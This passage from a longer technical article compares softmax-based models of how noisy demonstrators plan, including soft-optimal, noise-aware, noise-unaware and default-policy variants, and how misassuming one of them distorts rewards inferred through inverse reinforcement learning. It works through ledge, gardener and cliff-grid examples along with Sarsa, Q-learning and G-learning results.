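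Taste shocks do not justify the increase, because the formula for V assumes that the shocks are independent. If two recorded actions are the same action, they should have the same shock, so the second copy gives the person no further chance of a good shock. One remedy that Pitis discusses is to group similar actions, so that the agent chooses a group and then an action within it. A separate parameter controls how much the extra members add to a group's appeal.

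### Charging for departures from a default

Another remedy is to change what the demonstrator pays for. In the default-policy variant, choosing every action with equal probability is free, and the demonstrator pays a cost for departing from this default. The cost is 1/β times the relative entropy, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and here equals log n − H. The value of a state becomes

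V(s) = (1/β) × log((1/n) × sum over a of exp(βQ(s,a))),

which is the log of the mean instead of the log of the sum. This value lies between the average Q under even choice and the best Q, so it can never exceed the best action.

Splitting a state's only action into two identical ones now adds nothing to the state's value. But duplicating one action among several still shifts the mean towards that action's value, so a second way of stepping off would lower the ledge's computed value. To avoid this, the researcher can use a default distribution that need not be uniform and let the copies share the original action's default probability. Each term exp(βQ) in the sum is then weighted by its action's default probability, and the probability of choosing an action is proportional to its default probability times exp(βQ). Pitis notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly takes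 this form, with a reference policy as the default.

For a single choice, the uniform-default variant gives the same probabilities as the soft-optimal model, because it subtracts (log n)/β from the state's value without changing how the actions compare. Over several steps, the two policies still agree if every state has the same number of actions and no action changes how many choices remain, because the deductions are then equal whatever the demonstrator does. The policies can differ when one route offers more actions than another, as the ledge does.

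Fudenberg and Strzalecki cover both models with one parameter, κ, by subtracting κ × log n from the value of each set of n options, with β fixed at 1. In the soft-optimal model, κ = 0 and the person always welcomes another option. In the uniform-default variant, κ = 1 and the person welcomes another option only if they would choose it with probability above 1/n, where n includes the new option. They call this second attitude error-averse because it suits someone who worries about picking a bad option by accident.

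In one example, a student can start work now or go to college. Work leads to one job and college to a choice of two. All three jobs are equally good, and so are the years before them. With κ = 0 and little discounting, the student goes to college almost 67% of the time, purely because it leads to two jobs. With κ = 1, the probability is 50%. In another example, a reader who usually wants each issue of a magazine can subscribe or decide issue by issue at the same price. The reader with κ = 0 tends to keep deciding, while the one with κ = 1 tends to subscribe.

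Fudenberg and Strzalecki write that they would sometimes prefer a menu with one great option to the same menu with several awful ones added, because choosing takes effort and they make mistakes. They knew of no data on how often preferences for larger or smaller menus occur together with preferences for earlier or later decisions.

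## Computing the choices of a demonstrator who foresees errors and gains nothing from them

The soft-optimal model forecasts later randomness and also rewards it. The noise-aware model keeps the forecast and drops the reward. It has two equations:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + sum over s′ of P(s′|s,a) × V(s′)

V(s) = sum over a of π(a|s) × Q(s,a),

where π is the softmax of the same Q. The value of a state is the average total reward that the demonstrator will actually collect from there, errors included.

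### The ledge without the bonus

With β = 1, the walker averages −1.14 on the last step of the ledge, like the other two walkers. Walking on from the second step is therefore worth −1 − 1.14 = −2.14, and the same calculation gives the values of the earlier steps, back to the fork.

| Position on the ledge | Q of walking on | Q of stepping off | V | Probability of stepping off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
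| First step | −3.39 | −4 | −3.61 | 35% |
| Second step | −2.14 | −4 | −2.39 | 13% |
| Third step | −1 | −4 | −1.14 | 5% |

At the fork, the ledge is worth −3.61 and the road −4, so the noise-aware walker takes the ledge 60% of the time. A fence along the ledge would raise this to 73% but lower the soft-optimal walker's figure from 81% to 73%. Duplicate actions also affect the two walkers in opposite ways. If there were two ways of stepping off instead of one, the noise-aware walker would take the ledge 53% of the time and the soft-optimal walker 85%.

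The noise-aware walker is less safe on the ledge than the noise-unaware one, reaching the far end on 53% of crossings against 61%. It expects to make mistakes later, so walking on looks less attractive to it at the first step. This narrows the gap in value between its actions, and softmax produces more errors when that gap is small. The ledge is worth −3.61 to the noise-aware walker and −3.53 to the noise-unaware one, which wrongly believes it is worth −3.

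At β = 0.3, the noise-aware walker correctly judges the ledge to be worse than the road but still takes the ledge 49% of the time, because the noise that makes the ledge worse also makes the choice at the fork nearly random.

### A test for the bonus

*Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* (Ke, 2018) expresses the absence of a bonus as a condition on choices. For any set of options, Ke constructs a lottery that gives each outcome the same probability it would have if the person chose from the set. Someone who forecasts their mistakes correctly and cares only about outcomes should be indifferent between choosing from the set and receiving the lottery.

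For the third step of the ledge, the lottery could be a machine that carries the walker forward 95% of the time and throws it off the other 5%. All three walkers would value the machine at −1.14. The noise-aware walker also values making its own choice at −1.14. The noise-unaware walker would give up to 0.14 to choose for itself, because it expects to make no mistake, and the soft-optimal walker would give up to 0.19, which is its entropy bonus. Ke uses choices between sets of options because mistakes and taste shocks can look identical in a single choice but lead to different values for a future choice.

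The forecast does not require the softmax rule. In Ke's model, an action's probability can be proportional to any increasing function of its value, within some technical limits. Ke imagines a person who picks the better option 90% of the time when the two are worth 0 and 1, but only 60% of the time when they are worth 100 and 101. Softmax with a single β cannot produce both figures because its probabilities depend only on the difference in value. In game theory, McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium uses the same average over one's own noisy choices.

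### Why a deeper drop can make the ledge more attractive

*Essays on Decision Theory* (Ke, 2015) compares a choice between −100 and 1 with a choice between 0 and 1.01. Both options are better in the second pair. But a noise-aware person with β = 1 expects almost exactly 1 from the first pair and only 0.74 from the second, because they almost never pick −100 but pick 0 about 27% of the time.

The same thing happens on the ledge. If the reward for stepping off falls from −4 to −10, the value of the ledge rises from −3.61 to −3.01, and the noise-aware walker takes the ledge 73% of the time instead of 60%. This result depends on errors becoming rarer as their penalties grow. A walker who steps off one time in ten regardless of the penalty would value the ledge at −5.15 and prefer the road.

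Ke proves that this oddity is hard to avoid. It seems reasonable that improving an option should never lower the value of a set, that the set's value should lie between the values of its worst and best options, and that an option should stop mattering once it is bad enough. If a set has options worth 1 and 0, and the worse option keeps getting worse, that option eventually stops mattering and the value of the set approaches 1. Worsening an option cannot raise the set's value, so the original set must be worth at least 1. It also cannot be worth more than its best option, so it is worth exactly 1, as if the person never erred.

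The noise-unaware demonstrator's "max" is thus the only forecast that meets all three conditions. The noise-aware demonstrator sometimes assigns a set a lower value when one of its options improves, and the soft-optimal demonstrator values a set above its best option. Ke suggests that people who don't know how they will err may still sensibly assume that better options make a better set. This somewhat supports the noise-unaware model as a description of people who know little about their own mistakes.

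### Tasks with no last step

The calculation on the ledge starts from the last step. For longer tasks, *Sequential Decision Making*, a tutorial for the Python library FlipPy, has the agent look a fixed number of steps ahead and count everything beyond that as 0. The agent repeats this at every step with the same look-ahead. It therefore forecasts its own noise but wrongly assumes that it will look one step less far ahead next time.

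Without a fixed horizon, V depends on π, π depends on Q, and Q depends on V, so there may be more than one solution. Suppose that a gardener can either tend a garden today, for a reward of 0.2 and the same choice tomorrow, or abandon it forever for a reward of 0. Each day of delay multiplies rewards by 0.98, and β = 1. If x is the value of tending the garden today, the noise-aware equations reduce to

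x = 0.2 + 0.98 × x/(1 + e^−x).

This holds for three values of x, about 0.52, 2.99 and 9.98. At 0.52, the gardener expects to give up soon, so tending the garden seems barely worthwhile, and they have a 37% chance of giving up each day. At 9.98, the gardener expects to continue, and the daily chance of giving up is less than 1 in 20,000. The rewards and β are the same in both cases, and the gardener forecasts their own behaviour correctly in each.

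If a researcher applies the equation repeatedly, the result settles at 0.52 from a starting guess of 0 and at 9.98 from a starting guess of 5. Adding a last day doesn't remove this sensitivity. With 1,000 days and nothing at the end, working backwards gives 0.52 on the first day. If the gardener receives a prize of 5 for still being there at the end, the first-day value is 9.98, although discounting makes the prize worth practically nothing on that day.

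This happens because a softmax average can rise by more than the values it averages. With β = 1, a choice between 0 and 2 is worth 1.76 on average, and a choice between 0 and 3 is worth 2.86. The better option has improved by 1, but the average has risen by 1.10 because the person also picks that option more reliably. Value iteration is certain to converge if every round shrinks the gap between any two starting guesses. A discount factor of 0.98 is too high to offset the extra rise here, so the operation is not a contraction. For the gardener, a discount factor below 0.9 would leave only one solution, whatever the daily reward. The noise-unaware and soft-optimal models have only one solution at any discount factor below 1.

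Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, give what they believe is the first published example of a task with two solutions. The task has two actions, a discount factor of 0.98 and two states, one of which ends the task. They ran Sarsa, an algorithm that learns the value of its own noisy behaviour, at β = 16.55, and its estimates moved back and forth between the two solutions without settling. They also generated 200 random tasks. In 8 of them the repeated calculation did not finish within 1,000 rounds, and 3 had more than one solution.

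The problem therefore seems uncommon in random tasks, though these may have less of the structure that makes the gardener's forecast self-fulfilling. It also does not always cause trouble in practice. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports that deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate action values, got better test scores when the softmax average replaced the "max" in their training targets.

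*Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that the solutions match the points where a common training method stops changing the policy. The method gradually adjusts a policy towards more reward and more entropy, so two learners who start with different policies could presumably reach different solutions.

When there are several solutions, the reward function and β don't determine a single prediction of the demonstrator's behaviour. A gardener who gives up after three days may dislike gardening, or may have given up because they expected to. The observer must also assume which forecast the gardener holds.

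Asadi and Littman replace the average with an operation they call mellowmax, the log of the mean of the exponentials. The same formula gives the value of a state when choosing evenly carries no penalty. Mellowmax guarantees a single solution. To get choice probabilities from it, they pick a separate β in each state so that the average Q equals the mellowmax value. The resulting demonstrator still foresees its errors and receives no bonus, but its reliability varies from state to state. On the third step of the ledge, with mellowmax's own parameter set to 1, β is 0.43 and the walker steps off 21% of the time. An observer would need some reason to think that people's reliability varies in this way.

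"An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning" suggests that mellowmax could make inverse reinforcement learning more stable, and mentions Ramachandran and Amir's method among others. But that method applies softmax to Q*, so it doesn't have the instability that mellowmax is meant to fix.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

In the gym example, the Naive and Sophisticated agents differ in whether they foresee a change in their own preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* builds both from an agent with stable preferences:

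C(a; s) ∝ exp(α × EU(s,a))

EU(s,a) = U(s,a) + expected value of EU(s′,a′).

Here C gives the choice probabilities, α corresponds to β, U is the reward, and EU is expected utility. The world determines the next state s′, and the agent draws its next action a′ from C(s′), its own softmax. This agent is the noise-aware demonstrator in different notation, although the paper calls it "optimal".

To add time inconsistency, the paper divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of discounting, and lets C depend on d as well. The Naive agent draws its imagined next action from C(s′, d + 1), as though it will still judge everything from today's standpoint. The Sophisticated agent draws it from C(s′, 0), which is how it will actually choose at that point. Both agents imagine a noisy choice, so the Naive agent is wrong about its later discounting but not about its later noise.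 If k = 0, the two agents are identical.

Skalse and Abate's softmax agents leave out the noise forecast, so an agent can foresee a change of preference, its own noise, both or neither. In their gym example, with k = 1 and β = 1, the four possibilities give different probabilities of buying the membership:

| What the agent foresees | Probability of buying |
|---|---|
| Neither | 73% |
| Its noise only | 68% |
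| Its change of preference only | 27% |
| Both | 39% |

An agent that foresees its own noise is less keen to buy if it would otherwise expect to exercise, because it may skip the gym by mistake. It is keener to buy if it would otherwise expect to go home, because it may exercise by mistake.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* illustrates the two kinds of agent with a walk to lunch. Alice, who is Naive, takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and gives in. Beth, who is Sophisticated, has similar preferences but takes a longer path to avoid the shop. Given only Alice's path, the model's output is that she is either Naive or very noisy, and an observer who allowed only for noise would miss the first explanation.

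The paper also reports experiments in which people interpreted such walks. The 120 participants who had already seen evidence that the walker preferred the café rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Participants without that evidence more often suggested a false belief or a different preference. In a third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose donuts twice and reach the café once by the long path. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the participants (±7 points) agreed. The participants were close to evenly split, though a model without time inconsistency would have inferred a preference for donuts. Every agent in the model foresees its own noise, so the experiments can't show whether onlookers expect other people to do so.

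### A policy that expects too much randomness

A demonstrator can also expect to be noisier than it will be. In *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2025) study models that produce actions one at a time, each conditioned on the current state and on eventually reaching a goal. They call such a model's policy incoherent if it fails to anticipate its own later actions.

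In one example, a runner chooses between a ridge trail and a forest trail, each of which then forks. One fork on the ridge leads to certain success and the other to a chasm, while both forks in the forest lead to success with probability 3/4. The model starts from random behaviour, under which the ridge succeeds half the time. Conditioning on success weights the ridge and the forest in the ratio 1/2 to 3/4, so the runner takes the ridge 40% of the time. But once on the ridge, the runner conditions on success again and always takes the safe fork, so the first choice allows for a mistake that the runner will never make.

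If the runner used the correct chances of success, 1 and 3/4, the same rule would make it take the ridge 57% of the time. It would then be noise-aware in Ke's broader sense, with choice probabilities proportional to value rather than to the exponential of value. Karwowski and Douglas prove that repeatedly recalculating the policy from its own behaviour in this way makes it coherent in at most as many rounds as the task has steps.

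They also study retraining, in which the model learns from its own actions and conditions on success again. One round raises the ridge's share from 40% to 47%, and nine rounds raise it to 90%. The runner approaches optimal behaviour because each round starts from the previous policy and shifts it further towards success. They show that when actions have deterministic outcomes, retraining has the same effect as raising the inverse temperature, so it corrects the forecast and reduces the noise at the same time. They checked their results only in toy environments and leave open how much incoherence harms trained models in practice.

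## Where the models part at a cliff edge

Two changes to the ledge and the road make the models disagree sharply. One widens the road to two lanes, so the walker can keep left or right at each of its four steps, with a penalty of 1 either way. The other deepens the drop, raising the penalty for stepping off the ledge from 4 to 100. The table gives the probability that a walker with β = 1 takes the ledge. It includes the default-policy variant, which penalizes departures from choosing evenly among the available actions.

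| Road and drop | Noise-unaware | Noise-aware | Soft-optimal | Default-policy variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, drop costs 4 | 73% | 60% | 81% | 49% |
| Two lanes, drop costs 4 | 73% | 60% | 21% | 49% |
| One lane, drop costs 100 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 25% |
| Two lanes, drop costs 100 | 73% | 73% | 15% | 25% |

The noise-unaware walker behaves the same way in all four cases because it expects to walk perfectly, and a perfect walker's penalty is always 3 for the ledge and 4 for the road.

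### A wider road

With two lanes, there are 16 ways to walk the road, each with a total reward of −4. The soft-optimal walker gives every complete walk a probability proportional to exp(β × total reward), so the second lane multiplies the odds of taking the road over the ledge by 16. Each step on the road now adds an entropy bonus of log 2, or 0.69. The road is therefore worth −1.23, while the ledge is still worth −2.56.

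When the road is widened, the soft-optimal walker leaves the ledge because open ground offers more good options, not because it is afraid of falling, as an observer might conclude. A fence along the ledge prevents falls, but the walker takes the ledge less often with the fence (15% of the time) than without it (21%), because the fence takes away an option.

Adding a third lane raises the bonus for each step on the road to log 3, or 1.10, which is more than the penalty for the step. The road's value is then 0.39, the walker takes the ledge only 5% of the time, and a longer road would be even more attractive. As with duplicate ways of stepping off the ledge, the extra value is an artefact of how the researcher counts actions, unless the lanes differ from day to day in ways only the walker can see.

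The second lane doesn't affect the noise-aware walker's choice when both lanes are equally good, because the average of two equal values is that same value. If the second lane is muddy and costs 2 per step, this walker expects to take it 27% of the time, so the road costs 5.08 on average and the walker takes the ledge 81% of the time instead of 60%. The soft-optimal walker takes the ledge less often, 55% of the time instead of 81%, because even a muddy lane adds to the value it assigns to the road.

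### Paying for control

In the default-policy variant, the walker incurs no penalty for choosing evenly between two equally good lanes, so widening the road makes no difference. On the ledge, an even choice would mean stepping off half the time. Ruling out a drop with a penalty of 100 adds a penalty of log 2, or 0.69, at each step. Over three steps, this adds 2.08 to the penalty of 3 for walking the ledge, which makes the ledge worse than the road. When the penalty for the drop is only 4, the walker reduces the added penalty by accepting some risk of falling. The total penalty for the ledge is then 4.05, so the two routes are almost equally attractive.

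A fence would raise this walker's probability of taking the ledge to 73% at either depth, so the drop is what keeps it away. But once stepping off is bad enough to rule out, a penalty of a million for falling has the same effect as a penalty of 100. The number of ways to fall can matter more. If a researcher lists ten ways of stepping off and gives each the same default probability as walking on, ruling them out adds a penalty of log 11, or 2.40, per step, and the walker takes the ledge only 0.2% of the time.

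The penalty for control is also inversely proportional to β. With a penalty of 100 for falling, the walker takes the ledge 17% of the time at β = 0.5, 50% at β = 2.08 and 95% at β = 5. A walker whose β rises with practice would usually take the road at first and usually take the ledge later.

### Why a deep drop reassures the noise-aware walker

The noise-aware walker prefers the ledge whether the penalty for falling is 10 or 100, because softmax almost never selects such a bad action. With two actions, the expected loss per step is at most about 0.28/β, which occurs when one action is worse than the other by 1.28/β. On a three-step ledge with β = 1, the walker therefore never expects to lose more than 0.84 in total from its errors. Taking the road loses 1 more than crossing the ledge perfectly, so the walker values the ledge more highly whatever the penalty for falling. The ledge's value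 is lowest, at −3.61, when that penalty is about 4.1.

The limit is higher when more bad actions are available, and is 0.60/β with three equally bad alternatives to the best action. A longer ledge or a lower β also allows larger losses, and the walker may then prefer the road. But it avoids the ledge because of the prospect of many moderately bad errors, and a fatal drop deters it less than a shallow one. This seems an odd account of caution, since people generally keep further from a cliff than from a kerb.

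### Errors that ignore the stakes

Stake-independent noise, meaning errors that don't become rarer as their consequences get worse, removes this oddity. Suppose a walker takes a random action 10% of the time. If one of the two actions available at each point on the ledge is stepping off, half of the random actions are falls, so the walker has a 5% chance of falling at every step.

This walker falls on 14% of crossings. Its average penalty on the ledge, including the steps it completes, is 2.71 + 0.143 × the penalty for falling. This exceeds the road's penalty of 4 when the penalty for falling is more than about 9, so a walker who foresees such errors then prefers the road. The next table gives the value of the ledge to two walkers who forecast their own errors correctly.

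| Cost of the drop | Softmax errors, β = 1 | Random action 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3.61 | −3.28 |
| 6 | −3.26 | −3.57 |
| 10 | −3.01 | −4.14 |
| 100 | −3.00 | −16.97 |

On the last step of the ledge, with a penalty of 4 for falling, both walkers step off about 5% of the time. An observer who watched only that step could not tell them apart, but they respond to a deeper drop in opposite ways. Even if it acts randomly only 1% of the time, a walker that anticipates its lapses prefers the road once the penalty exceeds about 69.

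A wrong forecast also leads to much larger losses when the noise does not depend on the stakes. A walker that expects no errors values the ledge at −3 even when the penalty for falling is 100, so its average return from crossing is almost 14 lower than it expected. This shortfall grows in proportion to the penalty, unlike the shortfall under softmax.

If a researcher treats the same 5% as accidental slips, even a noise-unaware demonstrator allows for them. With a penalty of 100 for falling, it would take the ledge on about two trips in a million, compared with 73% of trips if its only errors are softmax choices that it doesn't foresee.

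### Q-learning and Sarsa

In a standard reinforcement learning example, learners move beside a cliff and make errors at a rate that doesn't depend on the stakes. They are ε-greedy, which means they take a random action with probability ε and otherwise take the action that looks best so far. The random actions help them discover how good the alternatives are.

Q-learning and Sarsa both begin with rough estimates of the value of each action and adjust them after every move. Suppose that a learner takes action a in state s, receives a reward R and arrives in s′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s,a) part of the way towards a target. Without discounting, the targets are

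Q-learning: R + max over b of Q(s′,b)

Sarsa: R + Q(s′,a′),

where a′ is the action that the learner actually takes next. The name Sarsa comes from the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action that the rule uses.

On the original ledge, Q-learning and Sarsa learn different values for walking on from the second step. Once the estimates for the third step are correct, the Q-learning target is always −1 − 1 = −2. The Sarsa target is also −2 if the learner then walks on, but it is −5 if the learner steps off. With ε = 0.1, the learner steps off 5% of the time, so the Sarsa target averages −2.15. Q-learning thus estimates the values that a noise-unaware demonstrator uses, while Sarsa estimates the values of a walker who allows for its own random actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the general result that if ε stays fixed, Sarsa converges to the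 values of the ε-greedy policy and not to Q*.

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), compares Q-learning and Sarsa on a grid. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, with a cliff between them. Every ordinary move gives a reward of −1, and stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. With ε = 0.1, Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and occasionally falls off. Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning finds the values of the better policy but collects less reward than Sarsa while learning.

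The grid is 12 squares wide and 4 high. A learner beside the cliff has a 2.5% chance of stepping into it on each move, because one in four random actions leads that way, so about a quarter of attempts to follow the edge end in a fall. Including the restarts, the edge path gives a total reward of roughly −50 per episode. A path through the upper rows takes two to four more moves but gives between −20 and −25.

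The same amount of noise does little harm when mistakes have minor consequences. In another of the chapter's grids, a crosswind pushes the learner off course, but there is no cliff. The shortest route takes 15 moves, and Sarsa with ε = 0.1 averages about 17.

If ε gradually falls to zero, both methods converge to the edge path, since no random actions remain to allow for. Sarsa's caution also depends on the kind of noise. If the learner instead chose by softmax with β = 1, stepping into the cliff would have a value at least 99 lower than moving along the edge, so the learner would almost never do it. A learner that anticipated its softmax errors would therefore have no reason to avoid the edge path.

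In this grid, the soft Bellman equation has no finite solution for a soft-optimal walker with β = 1. With four actions available, the entropy bonus can reach 1.39 per move, which exceeds the penalty of 1 per move, so the walker could increase its total value without limit by wandering around the upper rows forever. A finite solution exists only if β is above about 1.3 or later rewards are discounted.

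*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) repeats the comparison with more noise. At ε = 0.3, its Sarsa learner keeps a safe distance from the cliff, but its Q-learner does not. In a separate simulation, raising ε from 0 to 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the Q-learner's reward. That simulation uses the largest possible learning rate, so each new target completely replaces the old estimate. The effect is less robust at lower learning rates, where the learners explore more of the grid.

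#### Knowing one's own error rate

Sarsa does not need to be given the learner's error rate, because it learns the effect of errors from the falls themselves. It is therefore a better description of a demonstrator who has done the task many times than of one doing it for the first time. Expected Sarsa, a variant, replaces Q(s′,a′) with the average Q-value of all the actions available in s′, weighted by the learner's own choice probabilities. On the second step of the ledge, its target is always −2.15, whether or not the learner then steps off. The noise-aware demonstrator uses the same average, but with softmax probabilities instead of ε-greedy ones.

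van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues (2009), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa*, explain that using these known probabilities makes the updates less variable, which allows faster learning. In their cliff experiment, also with ε = 0.1, they averaged results for the first 100 episodes over 50,000 runs and results for 100,000 episodes over 10 runs. Expected Sarsa did better than both of the other methods at every learning rate they tried. Ordinary Sarsa came close in the long run only at the lowest rate. At high rates its estimates diverged, and it ended up doing worse over 100,000 episodes than over the first 100.

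Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that Q-learning in these experiments starts with detours well away from the cliff and moves closer to the edge as its estimates improve. Its actual results get worse even though its planned path gets better. Someone who watched only the early episodes might think the Q-learner was cautious, although its method never accounts for its own errors.

### A hike above a steep hill

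Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan use a similar landscape in an online book about modelling human planning. Alice is hiking and can climb one of two peaks. In the first version, the eastern peak gives her a utility of 10 and the western one gives her 1. Each step subtracts 0.1. A steep hill lies to the south, and falling down it subtracts 10 and ends the hike. The shorter way to the peaks passes closer to the hill.

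Alice is a noise-aware demonstrator, like the agent with stable preferences in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. In the first version, the ground is firm. Her β is 1,000, so she hardly ever errs.

Evans and his co-authors then make the ground slippery. At every step, Alice has a 10% chance of moving at right angles to the direction she intended. She now starts by moving up, away from the hill, and takes the longer route. The long route is still better in a larger version where the hill carries a penalty of 40 and the chance of slipping is only 3%. Because the chance of slipping doesn't depend on how bad the fall would be, it affects her plans in the same way as foreseen stake-independent errors.

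The book warns against confusing this noise in the world with softmax noise in the agent. It says softmax noise has little effect on Alice's planning because falling is so bad that she would rarely do it, even on the short route. It compares the softmax agent to a person who wanders when little is at stake but "pulls themself together" when the stakes are high.

This matches the noise-aware column of the first table, where a deeper drop made the ledge more attractive. The pattern holds only when β is large enough relative to the loss from falling. Reaching the eastern peak is worth about 20 more to Alice than falling down the hill. If β were 0.1, she would step onto the hill at least a seventh as often as she made her best move, so she would have good reason to plan around her own errors. The hike is a worked example, not an experiment, so we can't use it to learn which value of β suits real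 hikers, or whether their errors follow softmax at all.

According to a footnote elsewhere in the book, Sarsa accounts for the reward lost to its future random actions, but not for how exploring later could make an action useful now. For example, someone looking for a restaurant in a foreign city may walk to a busy street because of what they expect to learn there. Accounting for future random actions isn't enough to capture the value of that walk.

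### Soft updates beside a cliff

A learner does not have to predict its own ε-greedy errors to avoid a cliff, either. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2016) introduce G-learning in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*. It replaces the "max" in the Q-learning target with the value formula of the default-policy variant. They designed it for a different problem, which is that estimates are noisy early in learning and the "max" tends to select actions whose values happen to be overestimated. Penalizing departures from a default policy keeps the learner from committing to such an action too soon.

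β begins near zero in G-learning and rises as the learner gathers experience. At β = 0, the method estimates the value of following the default policy, which in these experiments is to choose evenly among all actions. As β goes to infinity, it turns into Q-learning.

In the cliff experiment, the learner receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 5 for falling. Falling or reaching the goal sends it back to the start. Fox and colleagues compared Q-learning, Expected Sarsa and G-learning over 250,000 steps, averaging the results of 100 runs. All three took a random action 10% of the time and otherwise the action with the best estimated value. Q-learning soon had a rough estimate of Q* and walked along the edge, from which it sometimes fell. Expected Sarsa quickly learned to avoid the cliff, and G-learning avoided it even better.

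Fox and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for departing from an even choice among actions. Near the cliff, the penalty is large because the learner has to rule out downward moves. Further away, it travels a greater distance but can act almost at random without much harm. The G-learner's values describe the noisy softmax policy that G-learning uses in its updates, which also happens to do badly near a cliff. They don't account for the 10% of actions that the learner actually takes at random.

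On the original ledge, which has one lane and a penalty of 4 for falling, behavior depends heavily on how a learner turns values into choices. In the default-policy variant with β = 1, the ledge is worth −4.05 and the road −4. A walker who chooses between them by softmax takes the ledge 49% of the time. A learner with the same values that chooses at random 10% of the time, and otherwise takes the better route, would take the ledge only 5% of the time. G-learning computes soft values but chooses by this second rule, so a small difference in value can keep it off the ledge almost entirely.

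The learner's caution is also temporary. In the cliff experiment, β rose by one millionth per step, so it had reached only 0.25 by the end of the 250,000 steps, and the penalty for control was still high. If β kept rising, the penalty would fall towards zero and the learner would come to prefer the edge, as Q-learning does, even if it still took random actions 10% of the time.

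## What is misread when the wrong model is assumed

To learn what the walker likes, an observer has to work backwards from the percentages to the rewards. If the observer has the wrong model of how the walker plans, watching more trips makes the percentages more precise but only makes the observer more certain of a wrong answer. In the three cases below, the observer knows that β = 1 and has watched enough trips to know exactly how often the walker takes the ledge.

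A soft-optimal walker choosing between the two-lane road and the ledge, where the drop carries a penalty of 4, takes the ledge 21% of the time. An observer who assumes the walker is noise-unaware treats the log of the odds as the difference in Q* between the two routes, and concludes that the ledge is 1.33 worse than the road when it is actually 1 better. If a robot that never slips carried the walker and relied on this estimate, it would always take the road and get 1 less than it could on every trip.

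Now suppose the walker is noise-unaware and the observer assumes soft-optimality. The road still has two lanes, the drop costs 100, and the walker takes the ledge 73% of the time. The observer knows the costs of the ledge and the drop and wants to find the cost of the road. From the odds, the observer infers that the road's value is −4, which is 1 below the ledge's. But the observer thinks this value includes an entropy bonus of 0.69 at each of the road's four steps, or 2.77 in total, and so concludes that the road costs 6.77, when it really costs 4.

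This observer still ranks the routes correctly, but only by luck. If the ledge had five steps instead of three, the road would be better and the walker would take it 73% of the time. The observer would again put the road's cost at 6.77 and wrongly conclude that the ledge, which costs 5, is better.

Finally, suppose a noise-aware walker faces the original ledge and road and takes the ledge 60% of the time. An observer who assumes noise-unawareness infers that the ledge is better by 0.39 instead of 1. This walker can expect to gain 0.39 by taking the ledge, errors included, but that figure understates the difference in reward between the routes. If the ledge had a toll of 0.5, a robot that never slips should still carry the walker that way, but the observer would send the robot by the road.

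### Where the errors come from

All three models use the softmax rule, so they agree on how to get Q-values from behaviour. If the demonstrator chooses a with probability π(a|s) and b with probability π(b|s), then

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = (1/β) × log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)).

To get a reward, the observer subtracts the value of what comes next. Without discounting,

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − expected value of V(s′).

The models differ only in V, the value of the next state. V is higher in the soft-optimal model than in the noise-unaware model, which uses the maximum over actions. The difference is −(1/β) × log p, where p is the probability of the most likely action in that state. An observer who assumes the noise-unaware model while watching a soft-optimal demonstrator therefore adds this amount to the inferred reward of every action, and adds most to actions that lead to states where the demonstrator's choice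 is hard to predict.

On the two-lane road, the soft-optimal walker takes each lane half the time, so the observer adds 0.69 four times and values the road at −1.23 instead of −4. On the ledge, where the walker is more predictable, the observer adds 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05, for a value of −2.56 instead of −3. The observer still values the road 1.33 above the ledge, as before, so watching the whole walk as well as the choice at the fork doesn't correct the error.

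An observer who wrongly assumes the demonstrator is soft-optimal subtracts these amounts instead of adding them. An observer who assumes a noise-aware demonstrator is noise-unaware subtracts the average loss from errors in each next state. On the ledge, these losses add up to 0.61.

### What remains uncertain under the right model

Behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward even when the observer's model is correct. The softmax rule reveals only differences between Q-values in the same state, so adding a constant to every Q-value in a state changes nothing. In terms of reward, this is like paying the walker 5 for arriving at some point and charging 5 for leaving it. Researchers call such a change potential shaping. It replaces R(s,a,s′) with

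R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state.

The observer also can't tell how a reward is divided among an action's chance outcomes, because only the average affects choices. For example, winning 10 on heads and losing 10 on tails has the same average as getting nothing either way.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof that, with β fixed, these are the only changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same in both the noise-unaware and the soft-optimal model. The two models therefore leave the same ambiguity about the reward, which is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because neither change affects how policies rank by expected reward. If β is unknown, the observer also can't determine the scale of the rewards,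 but this doesn't affect the ranking either.

The same reasoning seems to extend to the noise-aware model, because adding a constant to every Q-value in a state raises their average by that constant. The gardener's several possible self-fulfilling forecasts are also less of a problem for inferring the reward from behavior, because an observer who knows the gardener's exact daily chance of giving up can work out the reward of 0.2 whichever forecast the gardener holds.

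### Which demonstrators a model can misdescribe safely

Since the right model gives the right ranking of policies, any error in the ranking must come from assuming the wrong one. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how wrong a model can be before this happens. Suppose that the observer assumes model f and the demonstrator really follows model g. They call f robust to g if four conditions hold:

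- An observer using f would infer a reward equivalent to the true one if f were correct.
- f and g are different models.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
- Whenever f with one reward function produces the same policy as g with another, the two reward functions are equivalent.

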